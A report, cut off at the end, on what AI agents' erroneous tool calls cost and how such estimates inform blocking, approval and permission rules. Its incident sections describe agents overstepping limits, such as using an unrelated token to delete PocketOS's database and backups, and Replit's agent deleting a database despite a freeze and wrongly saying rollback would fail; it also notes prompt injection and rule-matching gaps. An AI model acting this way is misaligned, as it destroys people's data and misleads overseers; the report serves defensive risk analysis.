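# What AI agents' erroneous tool calls cost, and how the estimates set blocking and approval rules

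## What an erroneous tool call is and why its cost matters

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the next step to a person, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), describes this loop. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests that make another system do something, such as send a payment or delete a file.

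Some of these calls are wrong, and some of the wrong ones cost money. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper on agents in finance from IBM's financial regulation consultancy, IBM Promontory, ranks erroneous actions above incorrect text as the main risk of agents, because an agent can execute a trade or change a database without a person stepping in. A security team therefore has to decide in advance which calls an agent may make freely, which need a person's approval and which the system should block. Sensible rules depend on estimates of how much a wrong call would cost and how often one will happen.

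### One call from start to finish

A hypothetical company runs two AI agents. A payment agent pays its suppliers' invoices, and a database agent tidies its databases and can delete records.

Suppose a clerk tells the payment agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The company's application sends the model the request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, its purpose and the fields it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names the payment tool and gives values for the payee, the account and the amount. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the next steps. The application runs its own code with those values and returns the output to the model, which then answers the clerk or proposes another call. No money moves until the application runs that code, so a team can check the call first.

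The simplest check is of a call's form. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that compares each call with a register of known tools and rejects it if the tool does not exist or lacks a field the call uses. The consequence of these errors is a retry. The paper acknowledges that values that belong to a different tool pass if they happen to fit the form. A payment to the wrong supplier also passes if the account number is valid and the amount plausible.

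The system then checks permissions and can allow the call, ask a person, or block it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a type of rule for each outcome. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks block rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that blocks every command to Amazon's cloud service will therefore stop even a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. The program enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction in the prompt may change which calls the model attempts but not which calls are permitted. Because the rules match the text of a command, a rule against one way of writing a command can miss the same command in another form.

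An approval step is a point at which a rule sends a call to a person and the agent waits for them to allow or refuse it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which the system blocks plainly dangerous actions, allows plainly safe ones and sends the rest to a person. They sort actions by impact and by reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives people a larger role. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications request confirmation for sensitive operations and keep a log.

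If the call gets through, the payment system executes it and returns a result. Sometimes the result is an error, for instance because a date has the wrong format or the payment breaks a business rule. The standard provides for these error messages so that the model can correct the call and try again, and no money moves when the payment system refuses a call. But if a valid payment goes to the wrong account, the system reports a success.

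Someone also has to notice the error, which can take a while. IBM Promontory points out that an agent's failures are harder to detect because they may look like plausible actions, whereas older software would have stopped working. The supplier who received the money by mistake may not report it, so the error may go unnoticed until the supplier who is still waiting complains.

### Four kinds of error

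An erroneous tool call is one that the agent should not have made but that executes anyway, or one that has the wrong target, amount or scope. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Payment agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Pays an invoice that the clerk wanted to dispute | Deletes records that it should have archived |
| Wrong target | Pays a different supplier with a similar name | Deletes a table in the live database instead of the test copy |
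| Wrong amount or scope | Misplaces the decimal point | Deletes every old record instead of one customer's |
| Correct action without authority | Pays a genuine invoice before the manager has approved it | Deletes obsolete records when the task was only to list them |

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a clear example of an erroneous tool call. A user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls the tool that sends money and sends him $30. The user loses $30 minus whatever Daniel gives back.

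Agents often act on the wrong target because the request leaves something out and the model guesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports a similar result from an earlier benchmark. When a request lacked a required value, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. In another case from Anthropic's log, the request left the scope unclear. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a body of code), and the agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant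 only the copies on their own machine.

Calls that lack authority are the hardest kind to recognise, because they may still serve the task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for them in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They count an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords along with the rubbish. The researchers also ran Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated the limits of the user's consent. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without that statement and in none of the runs with it.

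The kinds overlap, and the branch deletion could go under scope or authority. She and colleagues instead sort errors into those of tool, parameter and interpretation. If a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests and it pays them all, the error falls under interpretation in their scheme and under missing authority in the table above. When estimating costs, the exact boundaries matter less than a fixed order of precedence, because a team that files one call under two headings will count the loss twice. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), which tests agents under realistic requests, uses a classifier that applies its rules in order and stops at the first match. The rule for forbidden tools comes first, and wrong values, such as a mistaken date or record number, come near the end.

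The kind of error does not determine the cost either. If the payment agent pays an invoice a day before the manager would have approved it, the error costs almost nothing.

### The same loss from an attack

An agent can also make a bad call because someone has tricked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other text the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Anthropic lists this as one of four causes of dangerous actions. The others are overeagerness, honest mistakes about an action's reach, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. An action's reach is the systems, records and money that one call can affect with the permissions it has. The programmer Simon Willison also treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about prompt injection.

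A sum sent to the wrong account is the same loss to the company whether the agent misread the invoice or obeyed an instruction hidden in it. But a figure that pools accidents with attacks describes neither, because their frequencies depend on different things. The frequency of accidents depends on how many calls an agent makes and how hard its tasks are, so a team can estimate it by sampling its own logs. The number of successful attacks depends on who is trying and what they stand to gain, and it can jump when an attacker finds a trick that works, so a year without attacks is weak evidence about the next one. Attackers will also tend to steer the agent towards the most valuable call it can make, so the average loss may differ too.

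Established security methods can blur this distinction because many of them were developed to deal with attackers. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critique of a widely used risk guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a NIST footnote explaining that "likelihood" in the guide is a score and not a statistical probability. Assessors assign the score from evidence, experience and judgment, using factors such as targeting, intent and capability. An agent that confuses two suppliers has no target or intent, so a count of past calls is the better starting point for accidental errors.

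### What belongs in the loss

Severity is the money a company loses when one erroneous call takes effect, minus whatever it can recover. It excludes the fee for running the model, which belongs in the agent's operating budget because the company pays it for good and bad calls alike and can read it off an invoice. That fee can be large. OpenAI bills for the tool descriptions sent with each request, and Huang and Zhou calculate that at 100,000 queries a day, the difference between a query at $0.0015 and one at $0.19 comes to $18,850 a day.

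Merely useless calls belong there too. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) finds that redundant calls are among the most common errors models make. If the payment agent looks up the same balance twice, the company loses a little time and a small model fee, but if it sends the same payment twice, the second call is a wrong action with real severity. A security team therefore learns little from a single figure for redundant calls unless it knows which tools the agent repeated.

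### Probability, severity and expected loss

Security teams already describe a risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In the NIST report *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to record both for each threat so that they can rank their responses. For a tool call, the two quantities are the probability that the call is erroneous and how severe the error would be. Their product is the expected loss.

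Take invented figures. A call has a 2% probability of being wrong, and an error would cost $1,000:

0.02 × $1,000 = $20

Out of a hundred such calls, about ninety-eight lose nothing and two lose $1,000 each, an average of $20 a call. The expected loss for a year is frequency (the number of erroneous calls that cause a loss that year) multiplied by average severity (the average loss from each of those calls).

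Counting errors without weighting them by severity can mislead. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of agents that access more personal data than their task requires, treats every category of data alike. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that improper access to financial data matters more than access to someone's preferences, and says that a severity-weighted measure would be better.

The same caution applies to reassuring statistics about ordinary use. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The share of irreversible calls is also a poor measure of money lost. Anthropic's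 example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer, may cost nothing, while a payment that the company can in principle reclaim may cost a great deal if the recipient has spent it. Anthropic also notes that a single error can have significant consequences. An average can conceal a tail loss, which is a rare loss far above the average, such as a coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's production database in 2026.

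### Why the estimates are in money

Every way of restraining an agent has a drawback, and blocking all its calls would stop it from doing any work. A check can stop a correct call (a false block) or let an erroneous one through (a missed error). When Anthropic tested an automatic check for Claude Code, the check stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls from the company's own staff and let through 17% of 52 real calls in which an agent had overstepped.

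Whether that is a good check depends on the consequences of each mistake. Anthropic reports that a false block in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, after which the agent finds another way. For a payment agent, a false block might mean a late fee and an annoyed supplier. Neither the two percentages alone nor a rating of "high" or "medium" is enough to decide whether the check should be stricter.

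Asking a person also costs money, in reviewers' wages and in delay. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on its business plans who let the automatic check replace routine prompts submit about 25% more code changes. This is Anthropic's figure for its own product, and the users who switched may have been faster to begin with, so it is at best a rough sign of what constant prompting costs. A team can compare the cost of a review with the expected loss it prevents. Later, the same comparison applied to false blocks gives the formula for the blocking threshold, the estimated probability of error above which the system automatically stops a call.

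A team that writes its rules without estimating what errors cost still assumes a cost. If it requires approval for every payment, it is acting as though the losses it avoids exceed the reviewers' wages and the cost of the delay. Stating the estimate as a range makes it easier to challenge. The figures may be guesses, particularly for damage to privacy or reputation, and expressing them in dollars can make them look more precise than they are. But if the expected loss exceeds the cost of review at both ends of the range, the team can require review without a more precise figure.

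## What recorded incidents have cost

In most public cases of an erroneous tool call, an agent deleted data. The people involved often describe the damage precisely, down to the minute or the number of rows, but don't say how much money it cost. The cases therefore show what a loss consists of better than they show its size. The main exceptions are two older errors at financial firms, where a lawsuit and a regulator made the figures public.

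### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test copy of the company's system when it hit a credential that did not match. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent then looked for another credential and found a token, a stored key to an outside service, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage at Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, along with the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

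The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Newer customers were missing from the database but still being billed by the payment system. He expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix, and he also contacted lawyers.

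Some retellings report the loss but not the later recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the lost reservations. Crane's post doesn't mention the recovery either, because he wrote it before the recovery happened.

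Later accounts agree that Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, which it describes as "apparently in full". Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer is back up with all its data. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), includes confirmation from both Crane and Railway. Crane's confirmation is stronger evidence than Railway's because he had just publicly blamed Railway and consulted lawyers, so he had little reason to play down his loss.

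Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he wrote his post, and the OECD entry gives that figure as the length of the outage. The complete outage was probably shorter, because by then his customers were working again from the old backup, though with large gaps. The missing three months of records took longer to recover, roughly two days. Leib reports that Crane announced their return on Sunday, while the copy of his message in Tom's Hardware is dated Monday.

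The restoration itself took very little of that time. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. Most of the delay seems to have come from getting the problem to someone who knew about the other copies.

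The lasting loss was mostly labour, including Crane's weekend of work, the rental firms' manual work and any remaining work to reconcile the old and new records. There was also legal advice and some lost goodwill. None of these accounts gives a monetary figure for any of these losses.

### Replit and a course database

The Replit case of July 2025 also looked worse at first than it turned out to be. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund but gave no public figure. Lemkin had reported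 about $600 in usage charges, but he incurred them before the deletion, so they do not measure what the deletion cost.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, gives a much fuller account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on alexeyondata. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Claude Code and Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and records what already exists in a state file. He combined the new site with the system behind his courses to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

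The error built up over about an hour on 26 February 2026. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to create everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course system. The agent then proposed using Terraform's destroy command to remove the duplicates, and he approved it because the reasoning sounded right. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, and the automatic backups disappeared too. Grigorev could no longer access two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

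Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster reply, and AWS found a copy of the database that he could not see. Restoring it took until about 10 p.m. the next day. One of its tables held 1,943,200 rows.

The only continuing expense he reports is the upgrade, which adds about 10% to his cloud bill. If the bill were $500 a month (an invented figure), the upgrade would cost $50 a month, several times the saving that led him to combine the two systems. He doesn't put a dollar figure on his night and day of work or the day without the course platform. He also built a nightly job that restores a backup and checks that it works, which takes time to set up and storage to run.

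Grigorev nearly lost much more. He had begun planning how to rescue the course then in progress, but he thought the loss of the older courses would be permanent. His data survived because AWS had a copy he did not know about, and PocketOS's data survived because Railway had one that PocketOS did not know about. A severity estimate based only on what these two ended up losing would wrongly assume that others can rely on the same luck.

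### A lost television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition, weeks before its premiere on TV4. The backup failed and there was no hidden copy. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the whole season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people are needed to redo it. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

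Accounts differ on whether an AI agent deleted the season. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources claim that Mastiff gave an agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4's explanation changed over the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then ruled out an agent acting on its own and pointed to the failed backup. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private.

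The later statement comes from the party that commissioned the show, which may know more than Aftonbladet's sources but also has more at stake. I would not count the case as an agent's error on this evidence. It still helps in estimating severity, because redoing a lost edit costs the same whoever deleted it. We could convert "several hundred days" into money using the editors' day rates, but nobody has published the rates or a total.

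### The AWS outage and the Kiro agent

Amazon disputes the cause of a smaller incident at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting 13-hour interruption affected a tool customers use to track their cloud spending.

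Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an engineer works under), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, without giving a duration, and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

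The two accounts can be reconciled, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a badly configured role then allows. They conflict more directly over a second incident. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", and the Financial Times later reported that, according to Amazon, the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

Neither account includes a money figure. Customers' own systems kept running, so the direct loss may have been little more than the engineers' time. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which could well cost more over a year than the outage did.

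### Money that agents sent or spent

Public reports of agents sending money to the wrong place are scarce. In one, a GitHub bug report, a user reports that Claude Code made an unauthorised transfer of about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar (roughly $1,446). One user's report is too little to support an average, but it illustrates that a loss of money is much easier to price than other losses.

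A much larger figure, $47,000, circulates widely as the cost of a runaway agent. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to an essay from GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform to prevent such failures. According to the essay, two of four agents researching market data fell into a loop, one sending requests for help and the other replying with requests for clarification, and ran up model fees for 11 days.

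The weekly costs in the essay ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Charges from after the fourth week could account for the difference, but ZenML's summary describes the $47,000 as the cost over four weeks. ZenML warns that the essay also promotes a product and that nobody has independently verified the company's claims about its platform.

Later versions tell the story more confidently but add no evidence. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, assures readers that the number is real, but cites only the original Medium essay and a write-up by Tech Startups, and repeats the same four weekly costs. Anhaia says the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice, while RapidFlow Automation, which names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy, says in *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* that the team found it on a dashboard. The loop is plausible,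 but the $47,000 figure is not reliable enough to use in an estimate.

A better-sourced bill is far smaller. Jenkins, a chief executive who builds his own agents, told Fortune (2026) that one of them had run up about $1,000 in a weekend, which he found annoying rather than serious.

Even if the $47,000 figure were accurate, it would be an operating cost and not part of severity. Crane's post mentions another unsupported figure, a "$57K CMS deletion" (a CMS is the software that manages a website's content), but doesn't say what the $57,000 covers.

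### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

The best public evidence on large wrong payments predates AI agents. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money, paying off the loan three years early.

One person entered the transaction, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. They had to override three fields in the bank's software to keep the principal inside the bank, but they overrode only one, which all three believed was enough. The third approval added little protection because the approver shared the misunderstanding that had caused the error.

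Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 a federal judge in New York decided they could keep it, under a rule that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. An appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022, holding that the lenders had reason to suspect an error and that the rule did not cover a debt not yet due.

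The severity of this error thus depends on when it is estimated. On the first day, the loss could have been as high as the whole overpayment, and after the first ruling it looked like about $500 million. The appeal opened the way for Citibank to recover that too, which would reduce the loss to legal costs and the cost of going without the money for two years. At a hypothetical 3% a year, going without $500 million for two years would cost $30 million.

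### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost money when its trading system sent out many wrong orders. On 1 August 2012, the firm began using new trading software, but a technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code, and a setting that the new software used for another purpose activated it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

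Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code there as well. Knight was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million.

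Knight's loss averaged about $115 an order over 4 million orders, a sum few firms would think worth reviewing, but about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. A faster shutdown would have saved Knight most of the money. At PocketOS, the damage was complete after nine seconds, so only a check before the call could have prevented it.

Both cases show how large an error can become when software has permission to move large sums, but they don't measure how often AI agents make mistakes. The figures are public because Citibank had to go to court to get its money back and Knight was a listed company under investigation by its regulator. A private company whose agent pays the wrong supplier faces no such pressure to disclose the error, so the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that such payments are rare.

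### Which costs anyone priced

The table lists the costs in these cases. It includes the television edit because of the kind of loss involved, although the cause is disputed.

| Cost item | Cases | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent wrongly | Citibank, Claude Code bug report | About $894 million sent, of which lenders withheld about $500 million; about 1,446 USDT |
| Trading loss | Knight Capital | More than $460 million |
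| Regulator's fine | Knight Capital | $12 million |
| Model fees (operating budget, not severity) | GetOnStack, Jenkins | $47,000, unverified; about $1,000 |
| Faster technical support | Grigorev | About 10% of his cloud bill, no dollar amount |
| Refund to the customer | Replit | Offered, no amount |
| Staff time spent on recovery | PocketOS, Grigorev, television edit | None; several hundred days of work for the edit |
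| Customers' time | PocketOS | None |
| Service unavailable | PocketOS, Grigorev, AWS | None |
| Delayed launch | Television edit | None |
| Legal advice | PocketOS, Citibank | None |
| New safeguards afterwards | Grigorev, AWS, GetOnStack | About $800 a month at GetOnStack, unverified |
| Lost goodwill | PocketOS, Replit | None |

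## Estimating the loss from one bad call

Few of those incidents came with a total loss, and another company's total would be a poor guide anyway, because the loss depends on what the agent could touch, which backups existed and how soon someone noticed. A security team therefore has to make its own estimate. It lists the agent's tools and their permissions, works out what each call could affect, judges how well someone could undo it, prices each resulting cost and gives the estimate as a range. To price the costs, it can borrow from FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that expresses security risks in money.

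### Tools, permissions and reach

The list of an agent's tools should come from its actual permissions, which may allow more than their intended use. PocketOS's token for managing web domains, for instance, could also delete storage. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such figures, argues that agents gain access as they take on new tasks, so a description written at launch soon goes out of date. A team can take the list from the system that manages logins, a register of tools or the gateway through which calls pass. Kovrr accepts a workshop with the engineers as a starting point if the team labels the result as declared by the engineers.

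Agents that can call other agents need extra care because their own permissions don't show everything they can access. For example, if an agent has three narrow tools but can also call a second agent with broad access to a database, it has that access too in practice. The chain of agents can change from task to task. If a team can't trace the whole chain, it can configure the agent so that it can't call others, and then the team can determine what the agent has access to.

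The team then writes down a typical reach and a worst reach for each call. For the payment agent, the typical reach might be one invoice for $2,000 (an invented figure), and the worst is the largest payment the bank or payment system will accept. For the database agent, a typical call deletes a batch of obsolete records, and the worst deletes the live database, along with the backups if the same credentials cover them.

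An estimate of the worst-case loss should include its probability. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, one of two standards that define FAIR, criticizes analyses that cite only worst cases because they leave this out. The other standard, *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, advises against mixing different assets or types of loss in one estimate. Deleting a test table and deleting the live database therefore need separate estimates, even if the agent uses the same tool for both. Emailing the live database's records to a stranger needs a third, because the data is still there and the loss comes from who has seen it.

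### Why reach alone misranks tools

Suppose the database agent can also label records, and one wrong call mislabels two million of them. An engineer spends an hour reversing the change with a script, which costs $100. The payment agent's wrong call affects a single payment and loses $900, as calculated below. These figures are invented, but they show the problem with ranking tools by the number of records they can touch. That ranking puts the labelling tool far above the payment tool, even though its wrong call costs a ninth as much.

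Kovrr proposes a grid that classifies actions by reversibility and scope, meaning whether an action affects one session, the whole organisation or people outside it. The version below adapts that grid, using invented calls by the two agents.

| | One record or task | The whole company | People outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Changes a draft invoice | Puts the wrong label on every record | Suspends a supplier's login |
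| **Partly or slowly undone** | Deletes a record that last night's backup contains | Deletes the live database but not the backups | Pays the wrong supplier |
| **Cannot be undone** | Deletes a draft that has no copy | Deletes the live database and every backup | Emails customers' records to a stranger |

Kovrr would first assess the tools in the bottom right corner of the grid, however many other tools the agent has. It says the consequences of errors can differ tenfold between two agents with the same reach, but it gives no data and has a product to sell. The argument for using the grid doesn't depend on the exact multiple.

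A call can also move between rows. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer only for a limited time, and a backup is useful only if it survives the error and someone has checked that it can be restored. The grid helps a team choose which calls to estimate losses for first, but it doesn't show how large those losses are, since an irreversible call can still cost nothing.

### The six forms of loss in FAIR

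FAIR divides the cost of an event into six forms, which work as a checklist. It covers errors as well as attacks, and one of The Open Group's examples is a person who enters the wrong command. The table combines definitions from The Open Group's taxonomy and the FAIR Institute's *A Crash Course on Capturing Loss Magnitude with the FAIR Model*, with invented examples.

| Form of loss | What it covers | Usually | Example |
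|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Income lost, and wages paid to people who cannot work | Primary | Customers cannot use the service while the database is down |
| Response | Managing the event, including staff time and legal defence | Either | Engineers restore a backup |
| Replacement | Replacing what the company lost | Primary | Staff re-enter records that no backup contains |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties, settlements and claims under contracts | Secondary | Customers claim credits for the outage |
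| Competitive advantage | Damage to what sets the company apart from rivals | Secondary | The agent emails a price list to a competitor |
| Reputation | Future business lost because outsiders think less of the company | Secondary | Customers leave after the outage |

Primary loss comes from the event itself and the company's own response to it. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of others, such as customers, regulators and journalists. The FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* classifies a fine as secondary because a regulator imposes it, even though the company pays it straight out of profits. According to the institute, every loss comes out of the company's funds, and neither directness nor timing determines whether a loss is primary or secondary.

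The distinction affects the arithmetic because outsiders don't always react. FAIR gives secondary loss its own probability, the share of events that provoke any outside reaction:

average severity = primary loss + (probability of a reaction × secondary loss)

In the institute's example, someone steals an encrypted database of personal information. Customers and regulators will probably do nothing if the thief doesn't have the key, but lawsuits and notification costs become much more likely if the thief does. A team that enters those costs as primary losses treats them as certain and overstates the loss.

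The Open Group notes that many organisations don't measure their losses at all, and that those that do often count only staff hours and equipment. For data breaches, at least, this leaves out much of the cost. *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, SecureWorld's article on IBM's annual survey, attributes about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million average cost to detection, escalation and lost business.

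### A payment to the wrong supplier

In the invented payment example, the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong supplier. The company recovers 70% of it and spends $300 of staff time dealing with the bank, the supplier and the accounts.

$2,000 × 0.3 + $300 = $900

For a payment of *a* dollars, the loss is 0.3*a* + 300.

In FAIR's terms, the $300 is a response cost. The unrecovered $600 fits best under replacement, which includes covering losses from fraud. Both are primary losses, and the example assumes that no outsider reacts.

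When a payment is small, most of the loss is the cost of handling the error. An error on a $100 payment costs $330, of which $300 is handling, and handling remains the larger part until the payment reaches $1,000. On a $20,000 payment the loss is $6,300, nearly all of it money that the supplier kept. The formula will be less reliable for very small and very large payments. Few companies would spend $300 to recover $20, and a company that had lost $500,000 would hire lawyers, as Citibank did.

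The 70% recovery rate is an average, and it may combine very different outcomes. If seven in ten suppliers return everything and the other three return nothing, the company loses $300 in most cases and $2,300 in the rest. The average loss is still $900, although no single error costs that amount.

### A deleted database

The second invented example is a deletion of the live database.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount | Form of loss |
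|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | | $4,000 | Response |
| Outage | 30 hours × $2,000 | $60,000 | Productivity |
| Data reconstruction | 20% chance × $50,000 | $10,000 | Replacement |
| Credits to customers | | $15,000 | Fines and judgments |
| **Average loss** | | **$89,000** | |

The outage accounts for two thirds of the total, so the hourly rate needs the most careful checking. The Open Group's taxonomy warns against counting delayed revenue as lost revenue, because some customers will buy once the website is back up. If the company normally takes $5,000 an hour and expects $3,000 of that to arrive after the outage, the hourly rate is $2,000. The sales department is more likely than the security team to know how much revenue is only delayed.

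Reconstruction is uncertain, but it is still a primary loss because the company itself decides to rebuild its data. The credits are a secondary loss because customers claim them. This example treats the credits as certain, but if only half of such outages led to claims, the entry for credits would fall to $7,500.

The deletion costs $79,000 if the backup is complete and $129,000 if the company has to reconstruct data, so, as with the payment, the average is not a possible outcome.

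The example also leaves out costs that a real estimate might need, such as the time managers and lawyers spend in meetings about the incident. FAIR Institute's *4 Most Forgotten Forms of Loss in a Risk Analysis* suggests using a rehearsed incident to estimate how many people attend and for how long. The example also omits the cost of doing the agent's job by hand if the company switches the agent off while it investigates. FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* expects that manual work to be a main source of loss when a critical agent goes offline.

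### How late discovery raises the loss

The loss increases with time because an agent can repeat its error until someone stops it, and the damage from a single error can grow.

To account for repeated errors, Kovrr multiplies the time it takes to detect a problem by the rate at which the agent acts. Suppose the payment agent has stored the wrong bank account for one supplier, pays that supplier $2,000 twice a week, and nobody notices for four weeks. The eight wrong payments would cost $7,200 at $900 each, but if one investigation covers them all, the company pays the $300 investigation cost once and loses $5,100. The team has to decide whether to count this as eight errors or one event, and use the same unit when it estimates frequency. The calculation explains Kovrr's claim that a closely watched agent with broad access may be less of a risk than a narrow one that nobody watches. The claim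 holds for errors that accumulate, but not for a deletion that takes seconds.

The loss from a single error grows as recovery gets harder. If the supplier has spent some of the money and the company recovers only 40% of the $2,000, the loss rises from $900 to $1,500. In the deletion example, each further hour of outage adds $2,000, so if nobody noticed the deletion for ten more hours, the average loss would rise from $89,000 to $109,000.

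Data breaches also tend to cost more the longer they last. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average cost of $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million for shorter ones. Delay probably doesn't account for the whole $1.33 million difference, because large, complicated breaches both cost more and take longer to find. The breaches also took 247 days on average to identify and contain, so a team can't use these figures to estimate the cost of an hour's delay.

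Under the FAIR taxonomy, an event counts as a loss only once someone detects it. That may suit stolen data, which can sit unused for years, but it doesn't suit payments. Money sent to the wrong account has left the company whether or not anyone has noticed, so an estimate based only on discovered errors will be too low.

### The fixed cost per record

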